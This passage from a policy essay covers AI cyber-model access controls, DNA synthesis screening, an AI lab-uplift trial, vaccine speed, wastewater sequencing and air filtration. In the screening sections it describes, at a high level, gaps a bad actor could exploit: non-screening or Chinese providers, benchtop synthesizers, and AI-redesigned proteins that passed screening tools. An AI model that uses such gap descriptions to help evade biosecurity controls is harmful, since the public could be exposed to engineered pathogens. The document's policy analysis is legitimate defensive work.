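His claim about speed is weaker. Maintainers had repaired 75 of 530 serious flaws when only a few dozen organizations had the best tool. Giving it to everyone would produce more reports for the same maintainers and would give attackers the same list of targets. The advantages he describes are real for a company like Google, which can test and update its own software, but a clinic that buys its software has few of them. He also observed that AI had mostly improved attackers' existing methods without causing a crisis. That was fair in July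 2026, but it is weak evidence of what will happen once the April generation of abilities is available without monitoring.

Saxe proposes defense instead of restrictions, but his case against restrictions doesn't depend on whether the defenses succeed. He thinks restrictions don't work, and that stopping the spread would need more cooperation between Washington and Beijing than they have managed on other issues.

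### Private money and the power to choose

Governments contributed less than the companies did, and mostly in staff. AISI tested Mythos Preview, and both AISI and CAISI received OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber for evaluation. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and the national cyber director's office were among the agencies that worked with Anthropic on AI security. An executive order of 2 June set up a clearinghouse for reports of flaws, which several agencies will share. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), OpenAI demonstrated its model to about 50 federal security staff in April and put government applicants through the same vetting as commercial ones.

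The companies supplied all the credits and donations in the table above. Anthropic also promised significant computing power for the government's own testing. Federal capacity was in doubt because several cyber officials had left the White House in the weeks before the suspension and the administration had sidelined the country's main cyber agency. A clearinghouse can sort reports, but it will not write patches for volunteers without funding for that work.

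People who fear concentrated power have good reason to dislike this arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A security company that gets the best model early can find flaws and build products that its rivals can't match, and the developer that decides which companies get access also sells to them. Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually run such work, but it kept control of admissions in the meantime.

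After the June order, the government as well as the developer controlled access. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that the government chose which organizations got Mythos 5 back first, and that OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the administration had approved. Access that depends on one company's servers can disappear in an evening. Defenders who had downloaded an open-weight model would have kept it, which is why Hugging Face's investigators had a model to fall back on in July.

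A decentralist could accept much of what Glasswing produced. A repair to Linux or OpenBSD is public, and anyone can install it without Anthropic's permission. Decentralists object to private control over who may look for the flaws. Published admission criteria, a right of appeal and an independent body to choose participants would answer part of this objection. Public money would also make maintainers less dependent on a company's credits. These changes would not fully satisfy someone like Buterin, because the most capable tool would remain on a few companies' servers. But releasing it to everyone in April would have exposed the hospitals slowest to install the repairs to attack.

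## DNA synthesis screening: a control outside AI

Unlike the restrictions on Mythos Preview and Fable 5, which limited who could use a model, synthesis screening limits who can buy certain DNA. A biologist who wants to study a gene can paste its sequence of chemical letters into an online form, and a company will make the molecule and ship it, so she no longer has to extract the gene from an organism. Companies sell RNA, a related molecule, in the same way, and both are called nucleic acids. Someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus or toxin might need the same service, whether his instructions came from a textbook, a closed model or an open one.

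### How a company checks an order

A DNA synthesis company compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks whether the customer seems legitimate. It then fills, delays or refuses the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains. If the software flags the order, the decision goes to an employee who can judge the match and question the customer.

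Most flagged orders are harmless, because dangerous organisms share many sequences with safe ones and vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of a pathogen. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* notes that these false alarms need expensive human review. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 1% of them, and an employee spends half an hour on each flagged order. The 1,000 reviews take 500 hours, about a quarter of one person's working year, and perhaps none of the customers meant harm.

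Companies began screening without a law requiring it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and in 2009 synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to run voluntary safeguards.

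### Gaps and repairs

The simplest gap is a company that does not screen, because a criminal who finds one can avoid the checks at all the others. According to ChinaTalk, about 34% of the world's providers are in China, where an American rule would not apply. Each company also sees only its own orders, so it can't connect them with what the same customer buys elsewhere.

Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory, create another gap because no outside company handles the order. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), recommends security certification for the machines and argues that cryptography would allow central screening even of devices with no internet connection. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026)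 say that, as far as they can tell, no one works full-time on securing these machines.

Comparing orders with known threats works less well for AI-designed sequences, which may not resemble anything in the database. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, describes a project to test and repair the screening software. The team, led by Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, used AI to redesign harmful proteins and found that some of the new versions passed the screening tools. The team treated the problem like a security flaw, and screening companies wrote and shipped fixes before the study appeared in *Science* in October 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The tests took place on computers, and the researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would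 have been dangerous.

In a later repair, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel built a program that screens an order as a whole instead of one piece at a time. *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*, a Vietnamese news report from Tin Tức, says that the program caught every disguised sequence in the test data without a false alarm. Real orders are more varied than a test set, so a company should expect some errors.

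Monrad and colleagues expect to keep making such repairs. They say that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself because ways of assembling genomes have improved, and that AI agents may have made many current screening methods inadequate without further fixes. They accept that screening could one day become weak enough for Sentinel Bio to give it a lower priority. Screening targets what Toner would call a fixed capability, because the equipment to make a dangerous sequence keeps getting cheaper and more common.

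### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the first federal guidance on DNA synthesis screening in October 2010, and compliance was voluntary. The draft had received only 22 responses in 60 days, according to HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010).

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to a firmer rule. Under a framework the White House released in April 2024, researchers with federal life-science money could buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed its screening requirements. Suppliers had to state publicly that they complied, keep records and report suspicious orders. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* gives 26 April 2025 as the start date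 for these duties.

Nine days later, President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that required agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed on 3 August without new guidance, leaving suppliers unsure which standard applied. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticized this uncertainty.

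The administration still supported screening. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which also promoted open models, called for every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers with strong screening and customer checks. It also called for enforcement in place of suppliers' own statements, and a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Yet the old framework continued to cause confusion. Its definition of a dangerous sequence was due to widen in October 2026, from sequences that resemble listed threats to any known to cause disease or toxicity. Eleven days before the change, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance on it had not appeared.

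The replacement policy arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, sets out the main changes. Suppliers to federally funded life scientists must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, apart from limited offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault.

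The rule does not cover private laboratories and companies that take no federal money. A bill by Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would cover them, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. ChinaTalk describes a narrower bipartisan House bill by August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | Cotton–Klobuchar bill |
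|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Federally funded life scientists | Federally funded life scientists | All US customers |
| Check on suppliers | Their own statements | NIST verification and test attacks | Audits and test attacks |
| Can a president withdraw it alone? | Yes | Yes | No |

The new policy takes full effect in October 2027. By then, Toner's buffer for known pathogens will have been running for about two and a half years, and the policy will still cover only part of the market.

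According to Big Think, the United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in 2024 and has said it will make screening mandatory if necessary, while the European Union's proposed Biotech Act includes screening safeguards. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Melissa Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell in the United States. A rule covering all American buyers would do this more effectively than the current one, under which foreign companies can still sell to private American laboratories without screening.

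### Why both camps support it

In June 2026, Amodei and Wang signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory. Wang had helped write the nonproliferation strategy that Toner opposed and had since become Meta's chief AI officer. The letter appears in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organize the letter. Other signatories included Kapoor; Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models; the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind; and leaders of several synthesis companies. The signatories wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

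They did cite AI as a reason for urgency, because models now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. But they called the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed". For example, an analysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that language models often gave novices wrong advice in a 2025 laboratory study, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Later models may give better advice, but screening would be justified even if they did not, because a trained biologist can misuse synthetic DNA without AI.

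The supporters want screening for different reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, offer it as part of an alternative to restrictions on AI. They write that society can act on the later steps of a biological attack "without imposing strong controls on AI development". In their view, good screening weakens the case for controlling models. Toner includes it in a strategy she calls "more realistic and less authoritarian" than nonproliferation. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends mandatory screening as one safeguard among several, and would still require biosecurity tests of high-risk AI systems before release.

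Screening is a form of nonproliferation, with certified suppliers, penalties and machines that need permission to run. Open-source advocates would reject most of these rules if a government applied them to model weights. They can accept them for DNA because a supplier has to make each molecule and can check the order first, whereas nobody can check each copy of a file before it is made. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because it is hard to build a weapon without enriched uranium.

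AI companies also give up very little by signing, since, as ChinaTalk observes, the burden falls mainly on synthesis providers. A signature from OpenAI or Meta is therefore weak evidence of which AI laws the company would accept. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) argues that governance must focus "not only on frontier models" but on practical controls elsewhere. That view is reasonable for biology, but it also suits a company that sells AI. Support from synthesis companies is more informative because they would have to do the screening, though many of them already pay for it and would gain from a law that made their cheaper rivals pay too.

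### Cost, secrecy and surveillance

Few people oppose screening altogether, but some of those who would have to carry it out or be affected by it object to the terms. Small providers worry about cost because much of it doesn't depend on a company's size. If software, audits and recordkeeping cost $150,000 a year, a company with 500,000 orders pays 30 cents per order and a company with 5,000 pays $30. A mandate could drive small suppliers out of business unless someone offers them a cheap screening service. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

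*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, gives biosecurity experts' reactions to the November policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed it but expected much more work for university biosafety officers and found some of its wording unclear. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it covers only new benchtop machines and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace old ones. She would also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help with natural outbreaks too.

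Companies value secrecy because an unpublished sequence may be a valuable trade secret, and eight years of stored orders would attract thieves. Cryptographic screening could reduce this risk by checking a sequence without revealing it to the people who run the service. It would not satisfy someone who objects to the government's role, since flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI and a harmless order can be flagged by mistake. Limiting how long agencies may keep reports about cleared customers would partly address this concern.

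Decentralists have a particular reason to be uneasy about screening, because the local vaccine production that Buterin wants is easier if laboratories can make their own DNA. A synthesizer that needs a remote server's approval for each job resembles the chips in his soft pause, except that the requirement would be permanent. But an unscreened synthesizer would give a small group the means to do great harm, and his program must also address that danger. Screening software that several independent bodies could run would suit him better than a single government service.

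### What public money would buy

Some of the work has no obvious private buyer. NIST must write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm that identifies them, verify the screening software, and run test attacks on suppliers. Investigators need staff to follow up reports, and someone has to update the software as AI-designed sequences change. The list can't simply be published, because it would show criminals what the software looks for. The White House made NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubted that the agency could count on the money, though it has a lot to do in a short time.

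The sums are probably small. Forty specialists at $250,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost $10 million. Another $10 million might pay for test orders, database upkeep and free screening for small companies. The total, $20 million a year, is less than the $29.5 million in prizes that DARPA set aside for its cyber contest. These cost estimates are guesses, but even if they were five times too low, the annual cost would be $100 million, the same as the usage credits that Anthropic promised its Glasswing partners. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, similarly calls funding for NIST and CAISI part of a "high-return, low-cost" policy.

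By 2030, Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, a criminal who chose a supplier at random would face an effective check 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). A criminal who knew which suppliers to avoid would do much better, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep criminals unsure which suppliers are weak. The November policy makes this harder, because honest buyers have to know which suppliers are certified. A law that covered every supplier would remove most of the problem.

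### Why it took so long

Voluntary screening by the largest companies made a law seem less urgent. *Double-Edged DNA*, an older essay in Issues in Science and Technology, defended that approach, arguing that regulations are "static and hard to modify" while the technology changes quickly. This was a fair worry, and the slow guidance on AI-designed sequences supports it. But however flexible they are, voluntary rules leave companies that screen competing against those that save money by not screening.

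Successive presidents then handled screening through executive orders, which could reach researchers quickly through their grants but were just as easy to replace. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that "policy whiplash" between administrations would discourage companies from investing in screening. Hopkins also blames gridlock in Congress and limits on what existing agencies can regulate.

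Kapoor and Narayanan's broader explanation is that resilience requires a legislature to pass laws and find money, and many agencies to work together, while a president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies. The Commerce Department shut off Fable 5 with one letter, whereas the screening policy came 18 months after the order that called for it. Broad agreement did not help much because most supporters gave up nothing by agreeing and no large group of voters was demanding a law. The signatories of the June letter had asked Congress to act within its current session. A week after the November policy appeared, NTI was aiming for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027 and would need new bills.

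## Vaccines, early detection and clean air: the slowest defenses

Once a pathogen is spreading, screening DNA orders no longer helps, and people need vaccines, drugs, tests and ways to avoid infection. Amodei and many others argue that biology favors the attacker because these defenses take years.

Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat—But It Can Outpace Them*, add to Moulange's reasons to think attackers have the advantage. They discuss protein language models, which learn from known proteins and propose new ones. Designing a treatment is harder than designing a threat, because a defender's protein must bind to its target, be safe for patients and be possible to make in bulk, and most AI designs fail at least one of these requirements. The training data also favors attackers, since many viral sequences are public while companies keep much of the data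 on toxicity and failed treatments private.

*Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) tested whether software could recognize a dangerous protein. Three leading prediction tools were given 13 pairs of viral proteins and the human receptors they are known to attach to. Each tool missed four to six pairs, and two missed the pair that lets the Covid virus enter human cells. This is bad news for anyone who hopes to filter the output of biological AI models. But the paper also describes attackers using such tools to check their own designs, and a tool that misses at least four of 13 known pairs is a poor guide for them too, so they would still have to do the laboratory work.

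Feldman and Feldman conclude that the United States should be able to design a treatment in days and manufacture it in weeks. They treat this mainly as a substitute for restricting AI, because people already have open protein models and can run them privately. Their recommendation depends on how many people could carry out an attack and on how quickly a government can respond.

### How much AI helped beginners in a laboratory

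*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

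Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. AI users did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, though this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

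The trial was too small for such a difficult workflow. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells than lighter users. The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences, and beginners could not recognize the errors.

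The results provide little evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 with only two weeks left. Later models make fewer mistakes, and people have had more practice using them. But the organizers supplied a working laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, so a real beginner would face obstacles that these participants did not. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

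The trial also left out trained biologists, who can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. Most of them work on defense, so AI that mainly helps experts could help defenders more, although one malicious expert might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Moulange proposes randomized trials with expert defenders, which would measure how much AI helps them.

### Operation Warp Speed

Vaccine development can take ten years or longer, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The fastest development before Covid took four years, according to GloPID-R, a network of research funders.

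Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus on 11 January 2020, and the first clinical trials began by the end of March. The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May, 125 days after the sequence was published. The health and defense departments ran it together and backed six vaccines based on several technologies, so that the failure of one approach would not end the program.

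The program saved time by overlapping steps that companies normally take in order. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), companies combined clinical trial phases or ran them at the same time, and some did animal studies alongside human ones. They also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked, so the government could have paid for millions of useless doses if a vaccine had failed. Every company still collected safety and antibody data from a small group before starting its large trials.

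Britain was the first country to authorize Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine, 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Americans got their first shots on 14 December, day 338. By the end of January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what the government had ordered for delivery by the end of March. Half of American adults were fully vaccinated by late May, around day 500.

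The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, and the total rose as it bought more doses. For comparison, *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), cites an estimate that the pandemic would cost the world economy $28 trillion between 2020 and 2025. CEPI is a partnership of governments and philanthropies that pays for vaccine research.

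Much of the remaining delay came from manufacturing. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. The government used emergency powers to give priority to 18 supply contracts and asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people for quality control at two factories. Better AI models for designing vaccines would not have solved these problems.

### The 100 Days Mission

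CEPI's goal, which the G7 and G20 have endorsed, is to have a vaccine ready for its first authorization and for large-scale manufacturing within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. CEPI estimates that combining the best practices from Covid would take 250 to 300 days. Reaching 100 days would require changes to almost every stage.

| Stage | Covid-19 | 100 Days Mission |
|---|---|---|
| First trials in people begin | By day 80 | About day 35 |
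| First emergency authorization | Day 326 | About day 98 |
| Evidence at first authorization | Infections in large trials | Immune response |

Scientists would make and test prototype vaccines in advance against representatives of the most dangerous virus families. When a new virus appeared, they would adapt the closest prototype in about five weeks. An existing network of hospitals would then test it for about eight weeks, while factories on standby made more. Regulators would take about a week to authorize it for the people at greatest risk, based on immune responses, and would keep collecting data on whether it prevented disease.

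Authorizing a vaccine before anyone has shown that it prevents disease saves the most time. CEPI accepts that this adds risk and says the world should attempt it only with the right safeguards. The prototype vaccines would also be less useful against a virus from a family nobody had prepared for, a serious limitation if the threat is an engineered pathogen.

Even if everything worked, most people would not have a vaccine on day 100. In the United States, half of adults were fully vaccinated against Covid about 174 days after a vaccine was first authorized anywhere. At the same pace, a vaccine authorized on day 100 would reach half of adults around day 274. Still, modelers estimate that Covid vaccines available within 100 days could have saved more than 8 million lives, according to allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future*.

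By January 2026 the target was still out of reach in many areas, according to the *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which is due to close in March 2027. In the secretariat's latest annual count, only three vaccine candidates for priority diseases had moved to a later stage of trials. Research funding for the priority diseases other than Covid had fallen by 29% in fiscal 2024, before the large American cuts of 2025. Spending on technologies adaptable to many diseases had risen by 21%, but the US government was the largest funder of those too.

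The system was then tested in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where health officials declared an outbreak of Ebola in May 2026. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine. Scientists had a good starting point because the licensed vaccine Ervebo protects against a related virus. Gavi's *The world’s first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* (2026) reported that the first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo was in human trials by 23 July, which was at most 12 weeks after the declaration. On CEPI's schedule, regulators would have authorized a Bundibugyo vaccine by early September at the latest.

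The main trial gave its first dose, of Ervebo, on 26 October, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). The trial uses ring vaccination, in which doctors vaccinate people who have been in contact with a patient. Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo* quoted a World Health Organization official who expected results to take several months. A vaccine made for Bundibugyo joined the trial only on 30 November.

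CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reported more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths by 13 September. By 30 November, the totals had risen to over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). A vaccine in September would not have prevented all the later cases. The region is remote, armed groups have attacked health workers, and many new patients were not on any list of known contacts, according to WFTV's *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026). Still, designing a vaccine took much less time than getting it into a trial that could show whether it worked.

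CEPI had money for several attempts, and by August it was supporting five vaccines designed for Bundibugyo, according to its *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026). The outbreak involved a natural virus with a known relative, so a vaccine against an engineered virus could well take longer to develop.

### Detecting a pathogen nobody is looking for

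Vaccine developers can't finish their work until they know the pathogen. Some other defenses work without that knowledge, so governments can put them in place years ahead. The Belfer Center recommends several of them alongside its rules for AI, including a national monitoring system, paid for by a trust fund, with legal deadlines for detecting outbreaks.

Infected people shed genetic material into sewage, sometimes before they feel ill. Most wastewater programs test for particular viruses, and officials in London and New York found poliovirus this way in 2022. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can pick up a virus that nobody thought to look for. The method could matter most for a pathogen that spreads unnoticed, like the one in the *AI 2027* scenario. The evidence is much stronger for finding known viruses than for recognizing new ones.

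The main difficulty is that a new virus makes up a tiny share of what is in sewage. Suppose that when 1% of a city is infected, one fragment in 100 million comes from the virus, and that analysts need ten such fragments to notice it. They would have to read 1 billion fragments per sample. To notice the virus when only 0.1% of the city is infected, they would have to read 10 billion. If infections double every week, this tenfold increase in sequencing buys

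log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 weeks

of extra warning, which is almost a quarter of the 100 days. At an assumed $1,000 per billion fragments, weekly samples from 100 sites would cost $5.2 million a year at the lower sensitivity and $52 million at the higher one, plus staff. These inputs are only illustrative, but each further tenfold increase in sequencing always buys the same 3.3 doublings.

Analysts would also have to decide which unfamiliar sequences are dangerous, and the tests by Feldman and Feldman suggest that software can't reliably identify them. Watching for growth avoids some of this problem, because a sequence that doubles every week in several cities deserves attention even if nobody knows what it does. Cities that already collect samples could add sequencing within months. A national system with trusted analysis would probably take a few years, and its warnings would help only if officials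 acted on them.

### Respirators and clean air

A respirator seals against the face and filters the air the wearer breathes. The common N95 type has to remove at least 95% of test particles. Room filters remove particles from the air everyone shares. Far-ultraviolet lamps damage airborne microbes with light at a wavelength of about 222 nanometers, which barely penetrates living skin.

All three reduce the amount of a pathogen that people inhale. A standard model gives the chance of infection as

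1 − e⁻ᵈ

where *d* is the number of infectious doses a person can expect to inhale, and one dose is the amount that would infect about 63% of people. Making the air four times cleaner divides *d* by four. A well-fitted respirator that lets through 10%, including leaks, divides it by ten.

| Doses inhaled without protection | Risk without protection | Air four times cleaner | Respirator |
|---|---|---|---|
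| 0.2 | 18% | 5% | 2% |
| 1 | 63% | 22% | 10% |
| 5 | 99% | 71% | 39% |

Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4. That is close to the table's figure for light exposure, such as a short meeting, where the risk falls by a factor of 3.7. For someone who spends days in a room with a patient, the risk may fall by a factor of only 1.4. Clean air is therefore more useful in schools, offices and trains than in a sickroom, where people would also need respirators.

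Respirators show clear benefits in laboratory tests, but trials in daily life find smaller and less certain ones, largely because people wear them badly or take them off. A stockpile would be most useful for people who have to keep going to work, such as nurses, power station staff and delivery drivers. Reusable respirators at $30 each for 50 million workers would cost $1.5 billion, less than an eighth of what Operation Warp Speed had committed by the end of 2020. If employers already had them, workers could put them on the day an alarm sounded. Employers who waited until then to buy them would have to compete with the rest of the world, as the vaccine factories did for their supplies.

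Portable air filters can go into existing rooms. A classroom of 200 cubic meters whose air changes twice an hour gets 400 cubic meters of clean air an hour. Adding two filters that each clean 600 cubic meters an hour would quadruple the total to 1,600. If the pair costs $500, equipping 3 million classrooms, roughly one for each public school teacher in the United States, would cost $1.5 billion, plus electricity and replacement filters. Someone can install the machines in an afternoon, so the program's speed would depend mostly on factories and school budgets. Rebuilding ventilation systems would take many years.

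There is good evidence that filters remove particles from the air. It is harder to show how many infections they prevent, since people in a filtered classroom also catch diseases at home and on the bus.

Far-ultraviolet light may clean a room faster than filters. In room-sized test chambers, it has removed more than 90% of airborne bacteria. Unlike older germ-killing lamps, far-ultraviolet lamps can stay on while people are in the room. But they produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with other chemicals indoors, and there is less evidence about the effects of years of daily exposure. They also cost much more than they would in mass production. Balvi's grants support such work, but widespread use is probably years away even with government orders.

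These defenses weaken the claim that biology always favors the attacker. The claim is strongest for vaccines and drugs, which developers finish only after the pathogen appears. A filter installed in 2027 would work in 2030 against a virus that doesn't exist yet, and would reduce colds and flu in the meantime. Publishing its design would give an attacker almost no help. But Ebola spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, so cleaner air would have done little for Congo. None of these measures would protect crops or livestock.

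These defenses are also ways of using an adaptation buffer. A school district could equip its classrooms with air filters within the four to eight months by which open models trail closed ones, if it already had the money and the filters were in stock. Building a library of prototype vaccines and standby factories would take far longer than any buffer gained by delaying the release of weights. A restriction on open weights could therefore end much sooner if its supporters accepted filters and respirators as enough defense.

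### The cancelled mRNA projects

An mRNA vaccine gives the body instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to attack. Manufacturers can change the instructions and keep most of the production process, which makes the technology useful for the 100 Days Mission. In August 2025 the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the American agency that pays for medical countermeasures, ended 22 mRNA projects, including an inhalable powder vaccine at Emory University. The government valued the cuts at $500 million, which the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat thinks was probably the contracts' maximum value.

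The United States had also cancelled more than $700 million for Moderna's bird flu vaccine that year. According to Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026), CEPI provided $54.3 million for the vaccine in December, less than 8% of the original sum. The United States also closed Project NextGen, BARDA's program for better Covid vaccines, and a group of federal research centers that looked for antiviral drugs.

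Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has long promoted anti-vaccine views, argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and that the money should go to safer and broader vaccines. The mRNA vaccines' protection against catching Covid did fade, but they greatly reduced severe illness and death, the outcomes that matter most in a pandemic.

The department's preferred alternative was Generation Gold Standard, a program of about $500 million announced in May 2025. It aims to produce broad flu and coronavirus vaccines from chemically inactivated whole viruses. If one of them protected against many strains, people could get it before a pandemic, which would be better than racing to make a new one. But this approach would not replace a method for responding quickly to an unfamiliar virus, because manufacturers have to grow large amounts of a virus before inactivating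 it.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, asked in April 2025 for at least $15 billion over five years. Its main concern was that China would overtake the United States in biotechnology. Better factories and a larger workforce would also help in a pandemic, but general investment in the industry would not necessarily pay for vaccines that have no commercial market.

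Either side of the AI dispute is harder to connect to these decisions. Feldman and Feldman called for standby factories and faster approval of treatments in July 2025, a few weeks before BARDA ended the projects. The Belfer Center, which also wants mandatory tests of AI models, asked a year later for sustained funding for BARDA and CEPI. Both favor the kind of capacity the government was cutting, so the two sides agree more here than they do about AI.

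AI companies have paid to measure the threat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, helped fund the novice trial, as did Sentinel Bio. Paying for a trial takes far less political effort than fighting a health secretary over vaccines. If either camp demanded that particular contracts be restored, that would be stronger evidence of its commitment than another general call for resilience. The June letter on DNA screening was likewise stronger because it asked for a specific law.

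CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, describes pandemics as a security problem and counts pathogens engineered with the help of AI among the threats. In February 2026 he asked governments and other donors for $2.5 billion for 2027 to 2031, partly to reserve factory capacity for 1 to 2 billion doses. In September, CEPI (2026) announced $240 million in pledges from Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom, a little under a tenth of the request.

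## Signed provenance for real content and mandatory watermarks for AI output

Air filters and vaccines protect people without AI developers' cooperation, but defenses against faked photographs, voices and text often need it, because one way to expose a fake is to have the AI system that produced it mark its output. Another way, which requires nothing of AI developers, is to let photographers and editors prove where their work came from. California's policy combines the two. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarizes the state's plan as labeling AI content "fake", labeling much real content "real", and displaying the labels online.

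Open-source advocates can support signed photographs without conceding anything. Mandatory watermarks for AI output, however, regulate models, and the requirement is hardest to meet for open-weight ones.

### How a camera signs a photograph

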